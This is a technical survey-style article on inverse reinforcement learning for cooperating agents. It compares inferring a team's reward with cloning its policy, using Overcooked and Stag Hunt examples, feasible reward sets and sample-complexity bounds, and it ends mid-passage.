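# Inverse reinforcement learning for cooperating agents: learning the reward or copying the policy

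## Background: teams of agents, rewards and demonstrations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step, and a program learns by trial and error to earn a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from recorded behaviour. Both problems also exist for teams, in which several agents act at once and the outcome depends on all of them.

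A simple example of a team task is the reduced version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Two players on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it. Every soup served gives both players 20 points. At each step a player moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with what is in front of it. If both head for the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so even crossing the room takes coordination. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results on the five original floor plans, and *NestRL* (2026) adds chopping, several recipes and partners who can each prepare only some of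 them.

A designer who wants two programs to cook well together has roughly four options. The first is to write a reward by hand, called a specified reward. This can be the 20 points per soup, but untrained programs rarely serve a soup by accident. Carroll and colleagues sped up training by adding smaller rewards for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup cooked and lifting the soup out, then gradually reduced these to zero. The second option is to add an intrinsic reward, a general-purpose bonus for something like reaching unfamiliar states. The other two options start with recordings of people playing. The designer can train programs to copy the play directly, or infer a reward that would explain it and train new programs on that reward.

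Copying the policy and inferring the reward both start from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and all agents' actions, without rewards. Demonstrations are useful even when the reward is known. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the team's reward as given and uses demonstrations only to make the task learnable, mainly where rewards are rare. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrations must also specify the task.

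### Markov games and equilibria

The standard model of such a task is the Markov game. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed it for learning agents that share an environment. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a transition function and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents. In the kitchen, a state records where the cooks stand, which way they face, what they carry and what is in each pot.

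A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a joint policy does so for the whole team. When the agents choose independently once they have seen the state, as Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume, the joint policy is a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$$

If one cook steps left with probability 1/2 and the other independently steps right with probability 1/2, both happen with probability 1/4.

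When agents share a reward, they all maximise the same function and the game is fully cooperative. The kitchen's 20 points are a shared reward, as is the 1.0 per dish that both cooks earn in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025). These rewards differ only in scale, which doesn't change the best way to cook, so recordings of perfect play can't be used to distinguish them. Individual rewards differ between agents. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with one order for onion soup and one for tomato soup, and a person who prefers to cook tomatoes although onions score better. A partner that hadn't been trained on such preferences spoiled the person's plan.

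The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma=0.99$, a soup worth 20 points now is worth about 14.8 if the cooks serve it in 30 steps and about 10.9 if they serve it in 60. Littman also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

The value function adds up what agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards if everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$:

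$$V^{i,\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The Q-function $Q^{i,\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the same expectation when the team's first joint action is $\mathbf{a}$ and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards. For example, a state where a cook stands at the serving hatch with a finished soup has a high value, and the Q-function in that state is higher for serving than for standing still.

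An agent on its own can look for the policy with the highest value. For a member of a team that value depends on what the others do, so game theory puts an equilibrium in place of an optimum. A joint policy $\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent gains by deviating alone, that is, if for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi^i$

$$V^{i,(\pi_*^i,\,\pi_*^{-i})}(s)\;\ge\;V^{i,(\pi^i,\,\pi_*^{-i})}(s)$$

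where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. In a ring-shaped kitchen, both cooks walking clockwise is a Nash equilibrium, since a cook who turns round alone runs into the other. Both walking anticlockwise is another.

Equilibria can also differ in how much reward they give, even when the agents share a reward function. Suppose the cooks can pass onions over a counter or carry them around it, and that they serve six soups if both pass, four if both carry and two if they choose differently. Both passing and both carrying are Nash equilibria, because a cook who switches alone reduces the number of soups to two. If both are carrying, they can therefore reach six soups only if both switch.

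A quantal response equilibrium allows for the mistakes people make. Agents choose better actions more often, but not always. In the common logit version, which goes back to Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in the 1990s, each agent picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected reward, given that the others are noisy in the same way, and $\lambda$ sets how reliably agents pick the better option. At $\lambda=0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the onion example, with reward counted in soups, there is a single equilibrium at $\lambda=1$, in which each cook passes about 98 per cent of the time. At $\lambda=2$ there are others, including one in which each cook passes only about 2 per cent of the time.

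### Inferring one agent's reward

With a single agent the Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, and inverse reinforcement learning began there. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the environment and an observed policy, and looked for the reward functions that make the policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the answer is a set of inequalities, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the definition of optimality. The observed policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, in every state $s$, its own action $a_1$ leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action $a$ does:

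$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V^{\pi}(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Since $V^\pi$ is linear in the reward, a linear program can search the rewards that satisfy these conditions. Many rewards do, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also covers the more realistic case in which the learner has only a finite set of recorded trajectories instead of the whole policy.

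Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the aim from finding the true reward to performing as well as the demonstrator. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$; for a driver, the features might be collisions, the current lane and the distance to the nearest car. The value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

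$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects, its feature expectations. A policy whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's earns within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total, whatever the true weights are, as long as their absolute values sum to no more than one. The algorithm alternates two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then solves a full reinforcement learning problem for those weights to get a new policy. Once the margin falls below $\epsilon$, some mixture of the policies found so far matches the expert to that accuracy.

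On a 128-by-128 grid, this learner performed nearly as well as the expert after seeing a few recorded trajectories. A program that repeated the expert's action in states it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. The comparison favors learning the reward, because that program is a weak way to copy a policy and the inverse learner had suitable features and an exact solver for the environment. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration per style were enough for the learner to reproduce five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

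Matching features still leaves many possible patterns of behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the greatest entropy, which has no preferences beyond those that the matched features require. In an environment without randomness, it gives each trajectory $\zeta$ a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

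$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^{\top}f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ counts the features along the trajectory, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, $\theta^{\top}f_\zeta$ is the total reward, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model gives a clumsy demonstration a low probability, whereas a strict assumption of optimality would rule it out. The weights are fitted by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrators' average feature counts minus the model's expected counts, so the two are equal at the best fit, as Abbeel and Ng required. Random transitions require an approximation, which holds if chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

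The formula weights whole trajectories, which affects the predictions when routes overlap. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that instead weights each single action by the exponential of its Q-value gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared on average 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action model reached 77.3 per cent and a prediction of the fastest route 72.4 per cent, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning a reward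 rather than from weighting whole trajectories.

### Copying the behaviour

Behavioural cloning fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, without using a reward. It treats each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label, and minimises $-\sum\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded pairs. Carroll and colleagues applied this to the kitchen using about 16 recorded two-person games on each floor plan, some 18,000 time steps. They split each game into two single-player recordings and trained a small neural network on 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of the partner and the nearest onion.

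Fitting a copy requires no simulator and no trial and error. When paired with themselves, most of the copies cooked about as well as an average person on three floor plans and much worse on the other two. Some got stuck because they kept walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck cook act at random. Errors can also build up as a copy drifts into states missing from the recordings.

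### What several agents change

A single agent may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, so it hardly matters which one a demonstrator followed. Freihaut and Ramponi point out, however, that Nash equilibria can have different values. A recording of a team therefore reflects both the rewards and the equilibrium the team settled on. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) question whether a team needs to have settled on an equilibrium at all, since people who meet for the first time do not know each other's goals and adapt as they work.

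Learning a reward has several advantages over copying a policy. Abbeel and Ng start from the premise that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the pot is moved to another corner, a served soup is worth as much as before, but a copied policy still contains responses to the old floor plan. Training on a reward can also allow a team to outperform its demonstrators, which imitation typically cannot do. Wu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from policies alone why a team coordinates badly, for instance because its members have different goals.

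Learning the reward, however, requires repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, an environment to run them in, and an assumption about how the demonstrators chose their actions. The learned reward may also transfer less well than hoped. *MA-UITD* (2026), a recent method that infers a separate reward for each agent, gets little evidence from demonstrations about rewards in states they don't cover, so its estimates there depend largely on the choice of model. A changed kitchen is likely to contain such states.

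Even a correct reward may not be enough to train an agent that cooperates well with people. Carroll and colleagues trained programs on the game's true score, with copies of themselves as partners. They then paired these programs with a stand-in for a human player, a policy cloned from recordings that they had held back. The self-trained programs struggled to match a plain behavioural clone in the same role. In the ring-shaped kitchen they usually kept to one direction of travel and repeatedly collided with partners who did not. Programs that trained on the same score, but with a cloned human as their partner, did better than both. With 60 real users, their advantage over the self-trained programs shrank to a lead on three floor plans and rough parity on two. The score was correct in every case, so errors in inferring the reward did not cause the self-trained programs' difficulties. They lacked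 information about how human partners play, which was in the recordings but not in the score.

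## What a team's behaviour reveals about its rewards

Even a designer who knew the probability of every action a team might take in every state could not be certain of the team's rewards. Some of this uncertainty also exists for a single agent and does little harm while the environment stays the same. The rest arises only when several agents act at once, and it can lead the designer to infer a reward that describes a different game.

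### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, whether by a team or a single agent. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) make this point for one-shot games between two players in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. Any other constant reward also fits. Adding 5 to a reward at every step, or rescaling it, leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

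Potential shaping changes a reward more thoroughly and still leaves the best behaviour as it was. It starts from any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,\mathbf{a})=R(s,\mathbf{a})+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

An agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole game these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. In the kitchen, let the potential be 4 for every onion in the pot, with $\gamma=0.99$. Dropping in an onion then adds 3.96 to the reward, each further step the onion spends in the pot subtracts 0.04, and lifting out the soup subtracts 4 per onion. With discounting, these amounts sum to zero however long the soup stays in the pot. Adding a constant to every reward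 is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

Each agent in a team can have its own potential function. Shaping the rewards with these functions changes each agent's total reward by an amount that no agent's policy affects, so the equilibria stay the same.

More data do not remove this ambiguity. For a single noisy agent, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour determines a reward on states and actions only up to potential shaping. Restricting the reward to states alone usually helps, because the shaping term normally depends on the action through the next state. It does not help with changes that happen whatever the agent does. For example, no action affects how fast a soup cooks, so reward can move from one cooking step to the next, adjusted for discounting, without changing the agent's behaviour.

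Shaping is harmless only while the environment stays the same, because the shaped reward incorporates the old environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a designer learns the shaped onion reward as a function of state and action, then uses it to train a cook in a kitchen where the pot is broken and no onion can be added. The cook still receives a reward of 3.96 for each attempt but never incurs the later deductions, so the best policy may be to keep trying to add an onion to the broken pot.

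### The feasible reward set

Freihaut and Ramponi describe the ambiguity using the set of all rewards that could explain a team's behaviour. For an observed joint policy $\pi_*$, this feasible reward set contains every joint reward $R=(R^1,\dots,R^n)$ under which $\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium. The set is defined by the same inequalities as the equilibrium, but with the policy given and the rewards unknown.

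If the agents do not randomise, the condition becomes more concrete. Take the joint actions in which all of agent $i$'s teammates act as observed. For these, a feasible reward has the form

$$R^i(s,\mathbf{a})=V^i(s)-A^i(s,\mathbf{a})-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^i(s')\;\big|\;s,\mathbf{a}\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V^i$ can be any function of the state, which produces the shaping ambiguity. The term $A^i$ is zero for the agent's observed action and zero or more for its other actions, which may be worse by any amount.

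For joint actions in which a teammate departs from the observed behaviour, the definition imposes no condition at all. A Nash equilibrium only requires that nobody gains by deviating alone, so rewards for joint actions further away never enter the comparison. With two agents and five actions each, the behaviour constrains 5 of an agent's 25 rewards in each state and leaves 20 free. (Freihaut and Ramponi print their version of the formula for all joint actions, which would fix those 20 as well. Their definition and their own example leave them free.)

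That example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the version used here, both earn 3 if they hunt stag together, 1 if they hunt hare together and nothing if they choose differently. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria. Suppose the recordings show only (Stag, Stag). A reward is then feasible if each hunter does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that meet this condition, shown here beside the actual one with hunter 1's payoff first.

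| Joint action | Actual game | Stag-only game | Mismatch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the stag-only game, stag is better whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. In the mismatch game, (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) become equilibria. Two agents that train on it may settle on one of these, and they would then earn nothing in the actual game.

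The new equilibria in the mismatch game depend on ties. A hunter whose partner hunts stag earns 2 either way. If the observed action had to be strictly better, the hunter who chose hare would switch back and the mismatch would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, with strict preferences in any game, a new equilibrium in which no agent randomises must differ from the observed one in the actions of at least two agents. Requiring strict preferences does not fix the stag-only game, which has no ties and still loses an equilibrium.

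In a game with many steps, a wrong equilibrium can lose the agents much more reward. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two agents choose between two actions once and then remain in the resulting state forever. If their choices match, each agent receives a reward of 1 per step; otherwise they receive nothing. One feasible reward makes the mismatches equilibria. If the team settles on one of them, an agent could have gained about 100 by choosing differently, with $\gamma=0.99$. Their theorem is worded as a warning about any method that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but the proof gives only one bad choice of reward, which again relies on ties.

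A designer can avoid ties by picking a feasible reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Freihaut and Ramponi tried this on a three-by-three grid where two agents walk to their goals. In the original grid, behavioural cloning did better while samples were few. They then changed the grid and trained new policies on the learned reward. When some upward moves failed half the time, the cloned policies still did reasonably well. When an obstacle blocked the middle, one cloned agent never reached its goal, and the policies trained on the learned reward did better. The grid was small enough to compute equilibria, which is intractable in general games.

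Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a narrower feasible set of only those rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the actual game. This would exclude both the stag-only game and the mismatch game. But to use it, a designer would need to know all the equilibria, including ones the team never plays.

### What mistakes add

A team that always hunts stag provides no evidence about what happens when both members hunt hare, but a team that makes mistakes does, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward the team loses by it. In the logit version of the quantal response equilibrium, the log odds of choosing stag over hare equal the reliability parameter $\lambda$ times the difference in expected reward between the two choices.

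Each hunter gets $A$ if both hunt stag and $D$ if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose hare gets $B$ and the one who chose stag gets $C$. In the actual game, $A=3$, $D=1$ and $B=C=0$. If hunter 1 has $\lambda=0.5$ and hunter 2 has $\lambda=1$, then in equilibrium hunter 1 chooses stag with probability 0.78 and hunter 2 with probability 0.89.

An observer who knows both values of $\lambda$, and knows that the payoffs are symmetric, can write one equation for each hunter:

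$$0.89\,(B-A)+0.11\,(D-C)=-\tfrac{1}{0.5}\log\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu}\approx-2.58$$

$$0.78\,(B-A)+0.22\,(D-C)=-\log\tfrac{\nu}{1-\nu}\approx-2.14$$

where $\mu\approx0.784$ and $\nu\approx0.894$ are the two probabilities before rounding. Hunter 1's equation contains hunter 2's probabilities, because hunter 1 weighs each payoff by how likely the partner is to produce it. Apart from rounding, the solution is $B-A=-3$ and $D-C=1$, as in the actual game. Neither the stag-only game nor the mismatch game satisfies both equations.

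The example comes from the February 2025 version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper, which prints $B-A=3$ although its equations give $-3$. It also introduces 0.5 and 1 as if higher values meant more noise, but the probabilities are correct only if higher values mean less noise. The main text of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, no longer includes the example.

Even this solution does not determine the levels of the payoffs. Adding 3 to both payoffs a hunter can get when the partner hunts hare gives $C=3$ and $D=4$. Both differences stay the same, and so does the predicted behaviour. But the pair now does best by hunting hare together, for 4 each. Agents that train on this reward and find its best outcome would earn 1 each in the actual game when they could have had 3. The hunters' behaviour cannot rule this reward out, because neither hunter controls what the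 other does, so each one's choices depend only on how its own options compare.

The example also works only because the hunters are noisy to different degrees. If both have $\lambda=1$, both choose stag about 94 per cent of the time and the two equations become one:

$$0.94\,(B-A)+0.06\,(D-C)\approx-2.76$$

Many pairs of differences satisfy this. The stag-only game does if all its payoffs are multiplied by about 1.4, and the mismatch game does if all its are multiplied by about 5.2, so noise alone rules out neither game. When the hunters differ only slightly, the two equations are nearly the same, and small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the payoffs. With probabilities of 0.78 and 0.89, solving the equations means dividing by their difference, 0.11, which multiplies errors by about nine.

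Freihaut and Ramponi also tested numerically whether noise helps, using the long game with matching and mismatched choices. Rewards fitted to a noisy equilibrium created no new pure-strategy equilibria, and they correlated much better with the actual rewards than those fitted to a Nash equilibrium. In the noisy Stag Hunt, however, some rewards that fit the behaviour do create new equilibria, so this result must depend partly on the game and on how their method picks a reward.

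They also argue that noise leaves only one equilibrium, so a designer need not worry about which one the team has settled on, but as in the onion example, this is true only if there is enough noise. The equations for the payoffs hold in every equilibrium of the noisy agents, so inference still works, but agents trained on the resulting reward may settle on a different equilibrium from the original team's.

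All of this assumes the observer knows $\lambda$. Rewards and $\lambda$ affect choices only through their product, so a careful team with small rewards behaves like a careless team with large ones. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) aims to infer the rewards and $\lambda$ together, which requires a further assumption to fix the scale.

### Counting what behaviour determines

The Stag Hunt equations extend to games with many steps. There the noisy agents maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness, and Freihaut and Ramponi derive a condition that, in the notation used here, reads

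$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(\mathbf{a}^{-i}\mid s)\,R^i(s,a^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i})=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)+V^i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\pi^{-i}}(s'\mid s,a^i)\,V^i(s')$$

The left side is the reward agent $i$ gets for its own action, averaged over its teammates' actions. The right side contains the agent's policy, an arbitrary function $V^i$ and the transition probabilities $P^{\pi^{-i}}$, which are averaged in the same way. Agent $i$ is in effect a single agent whose environment includes its teammates, and its behaviour determines the averaged reward up to shaping. The rewards for the teammates' different actions can vary as long as their average stays the same.

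A team's policies provide too few numbers to determine its shared reward. An agent with $k$ actions has $k$ probabilities in each state, but they sum to one, so only $k-1$ are independent. A team of $n$ agents therefore provides $n(k-1)$ independent numbers per state, whereas a shared reward has a value for each of the $k^n$ joint actions.

| Agents with five actions each | Numbers from behaviour, per state | Values of a shared reward, per state |
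|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 25 |
| 3 | 12 | 125 |
| 4 | 16 | 625 |

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, derive the same count for two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, their behaviour gives $m+n-2$ linear equations for a single payoff table. A shared reward is also a single table, so the same count applies after a change of sign. If each agent has its own reward, two agents with five actions each still give 8 equations, but their two tables contain 50 unknowns.

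Counting how often each pair of actions occurs gives an observer no further information when the agents choose independently. The frequency of a pair is then the product of two individual frequencies, so all 25 pair frequencies follow from the same 8 numbers.

The situation improves if an agent can see what its teammates are doing before it chooses. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, study how to recover hidden payment rules, such as those of an online platform, from the behaviour of the people or programs using it. They show that if agent $i$ responds to its teammates' action $\mathbf{b}$ with logit noise, then

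$$R^i(a,\mathbf{b})-R^i(a',\mathbf{b})=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{p(a\mid\mathbf{b})}{p(a'\mid\mathbf{b})}$$

If each agent has five actions, this gives an agent four reward differences for each of its partner's five actions, 20 in all, instead of four averages. There is still a separate unknown constant for each of the partner's actions. If the reward is shared and each agent responds to the other in some of the recordings, the differences link all 25 values and leave only one constant unknown. However, the teammates must try the various actions, and An and Du list poor coverage as one of their method's limitations. The cooks in the kitchen do not meet the condition of responding to each other's current action, because they move at the same time and each sees the other's choice only in the next state.

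### Assumptions that narrow the set

Knowing that the reward is shared removes a large part of the ambiguity. In the Stag Hunt, a shared reward must give both hunters the same payoff when they choose differently, so $B=C$. This rules out the misleading version with $C=3$ and $B=0$. Since $B-A=-3$ and $D-C=1$, it also follows that hunting stag together is worth 2 more than hunting hare together. Only a constant added to every payoff remains unknown.

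This result needs the symmetry of the Stag Hunt and the different noise levels. With two agents, five actions and no further structure, a shared reward has 17 more unknowns than equations, and one of these 17 degrees of freedom is the harmless constant. Describing the reward with fewer numbers can help. Liao and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the weights are unique exactly when $d$ of the equations are independent. For two agents with five actions in a one-shot game, this allows at most eight features. The equally noisy hunters fail this test because their two equations are the same.

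If a central controller chooses the whole joint action, there is no averaging. The team is then a single agent with $k^n$ actions, and its mistakes are in choosing joint actions. With $\lambda=1$, a controller of both hunters would choose (Stag, Stag) 81 per cent of the time, (Hare, Hare) 11 per cent and each mismatch 4 per cent. The logs of the ratios between these frequencies give every payoff difference, including the difference of 2 between (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). In a game with many steps, a single-agent theorem that Freihaut and Ramponi restate applies, and it leaves only shaping undetermined. This model might fit one person who moves both cooks, but it does not fit two people who choose separately.

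Separable rewards are a third possibility. Such a reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action, so for two agents

$$R^i(s,a,b)=R^i_A(s,a)+R^i_B(s,b)$$

If the reward is separable, meaning it is a sum of one term for each agent's action, an agent's own action changes its reward by the same amount whatever its partner does. Averaging over the partner's actions therefore preserves that change. When the agents share a reward, each agent's behaviour gives information about the term for its own actions, so together they cover both terms. When they have individual rewards, an agent's behaviour gives no direct evidence of how much it likes its partner's actions. Even with a separable reward, the ambiguity from reward shaping remains, and Freihaut and Ramponi need a second environment or a different partner to remove it.

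The score in the simple kitchen is separable. Serving a soup earns 20 points whichever cook does it, and the cooks need to coordinate only because of the transitions, for example when they block each other. The score in the Stag Hunt is not separable, because choosing stag gains 3 if the partner also chooses it and loses 1 otherwise.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar assumption. Each agent has its own reward, which depends only on the state and that agent's action, and it also gives some weight to the other agents' own rewards. They argue that restricting own rewards in this way excludes nothing, because the state can record any interaction. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the hunters' choices would lead to one of four states, and the payoff would depend on that state. They prove that if the observer knows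 the weights and the noise level, the agents' own rewards are unique up to shaping.

But the shaping term in their result averages the next state over the teammates' policies, which brings back the old ambiguity. Shaping can move a hunter's payoff from the four later states back to the original choice, where it becomes an average over the partner's behaviour. The resulting reward for choosing stag is correct for the observed partner but wrong for one who usually hunts hare. Villin and Dimitrakakis resolve the ambiguity by observing the same agents in several groups.

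### How many observations it takes

So far the observer has known the team's policies and the environment exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also calculate how many samples are enough to estimate them. They assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and joint action, and sample every combination equally often. For a team that plays a Nash equilibrium without randomising, the number of samples is of order

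$$\tilde{O}\!\left(|S|\times|A^1|\times\cdots\times|A^n|\times\Big(\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A^i|$ the number of actions of agent $i$ and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The Nash gap, which is the most any one agent could gain by deviating from the learned joint policy, measures the error $\epsilon$. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

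The product $|A^1|\times\cdots\times|A^n|$ makes the bound grow exponentially with the number of agents. The algorithm estimates where each joint action leads in each state, and every additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions. With the kitchen's six actions per cook, there are 36 joint actions for two cooks, 1,296 for four and about 60 million for ten. Learning the team's policy takes few samples by comparison, because one observation of each agent in each state shows what it does there. If the designer already has an exact model of the environment, the exponential part of the sample requirement disappears. The bound applies to one algorithm that samples everything uniformly, so a better method might need fewer samples.

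For two noisy agents, the bound has the same form with an additional factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which either agent takes any action. If that probability is 1 per cent, the factor is 100 million. The factor reflects the difficulty of learning rewards from a competent team's mistakes, which are informative but rare.

Barbara and colleagues study one-shot games between two players, which have no transitions to estimate, to isolate how many observations are needed to learn the policies. That number grows only linearly with the number of actions, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Rare actions are again the difficulty. In an exact Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses, even once in a million games, must be exactly as good as the others it uses, while an action it never uses may be worse. An observer who has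 seen a thousand games can't tell whether an action is that rare or never used, although the two cases allow very different payoffs. If every action in use has a probability of at least 1 per cent, about 300 observations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing any given one.

Allowing for approximate equilibria, in which players may lose up to $\alpha$ in payoff by not choosing their best action, also helps. A rarely used action then no longer has to be exactly as good as the rest, and the set of feasible payoffs changes gradually with the observed frequencies. The number of observations needed is then roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$.

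These results concern how accurately an observer can estimate the feasible set. Even a perfect estimate, from unlimited recordings of (Stag, Stag), would contain both the stag-only game and the mismatch game. Barbara and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the whole set first and later choosing a reward from it by a criterion that suits the application. *MA-UITD* instead estimates a single reward for each agent, without claiming it is the true one. It assumes that rewards depend only on the state the agents arrive in, then searches for rewards that make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do.

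## Choosing the demonstrations and the assumptions about the demonstrators

Before fitting a reward, a designer decides whom to record, with which partners, and what to assume about how the demonstrators choose their actions. These decisions determine which rewards are consistent with the recordings. If the recordings lack the information needed to tell those rewards apart, a better algorithm can only choose among them by adding assumptions.

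### Whom to record

Ideally, each agent has its own human demonstrator. One person can rarely steer several robots at once, so *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses round-robin behaviour cloning. The person controls one robot for an episode or more while the others follow their current policies, then moves to the next robot. After each round, every robot's policy is refitted to the actions the person took when controlling that robot. In the original work on this procedure, 30 to 50 demonstrations per agent were enough for good performance. The PegMARL method instead uses recordings of each agent alone. These contain no evidence about cooperation, so the agents have to learn it from the task reward.

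Both methods take the task reward as given. Inferring the reward from round-robin recordings would require care, because the person controls only one agent in each episode. The others follow half-trained policies that may not be in equilibrium. An observer who treated the whole joint action as evidence would mistake the policies' early errors for the team's preferences. The person's own actions remain usable if the observer treats the teammates as part of the environment. These actions may be especially informative, since they include responses to mistakes that a practised team seldom makes.

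### What the demonstrators optimise

The simplest assumption is that one controller chooses the joint action to maximise a shared reward. Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues (2010) trained a central agent of this kind to coordinate traffic routing. But according to Wu and colleagues, each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment while the method learns the agents' rewards.

Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use financial markets to explain when an agent can reasonably treat the others as background. In a market with many traders, individual actions largely cancel out, so each trader can model the rest as random noise. In a market with a few dominant traders, each has to anticipate the others. Two cooks in a narrow kitchen are closer to the second case. The single-agent method that Lin and colleagues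 use for comparison also infers a reward that depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so it can't represent the one-shot Stag Hunt, where hunting stag is rewarded only when the other player hunts it too.

Lin and colleagues instead model both agents and distinguish five assumptions about what a pair is doing. One involves a correlated equilibrium, in which a common signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation.

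| Assumption | What the recorded behaviour must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | No joint action gives a higher total reward |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which each agent gets the most it could get from any joint action |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which no agent loses if the other changes its action |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward |
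| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward |

In a game with many steps, the same conditions apply in every state, with Q-values in place of one-step rewards. A cooperative strategy, for example, must satisfy

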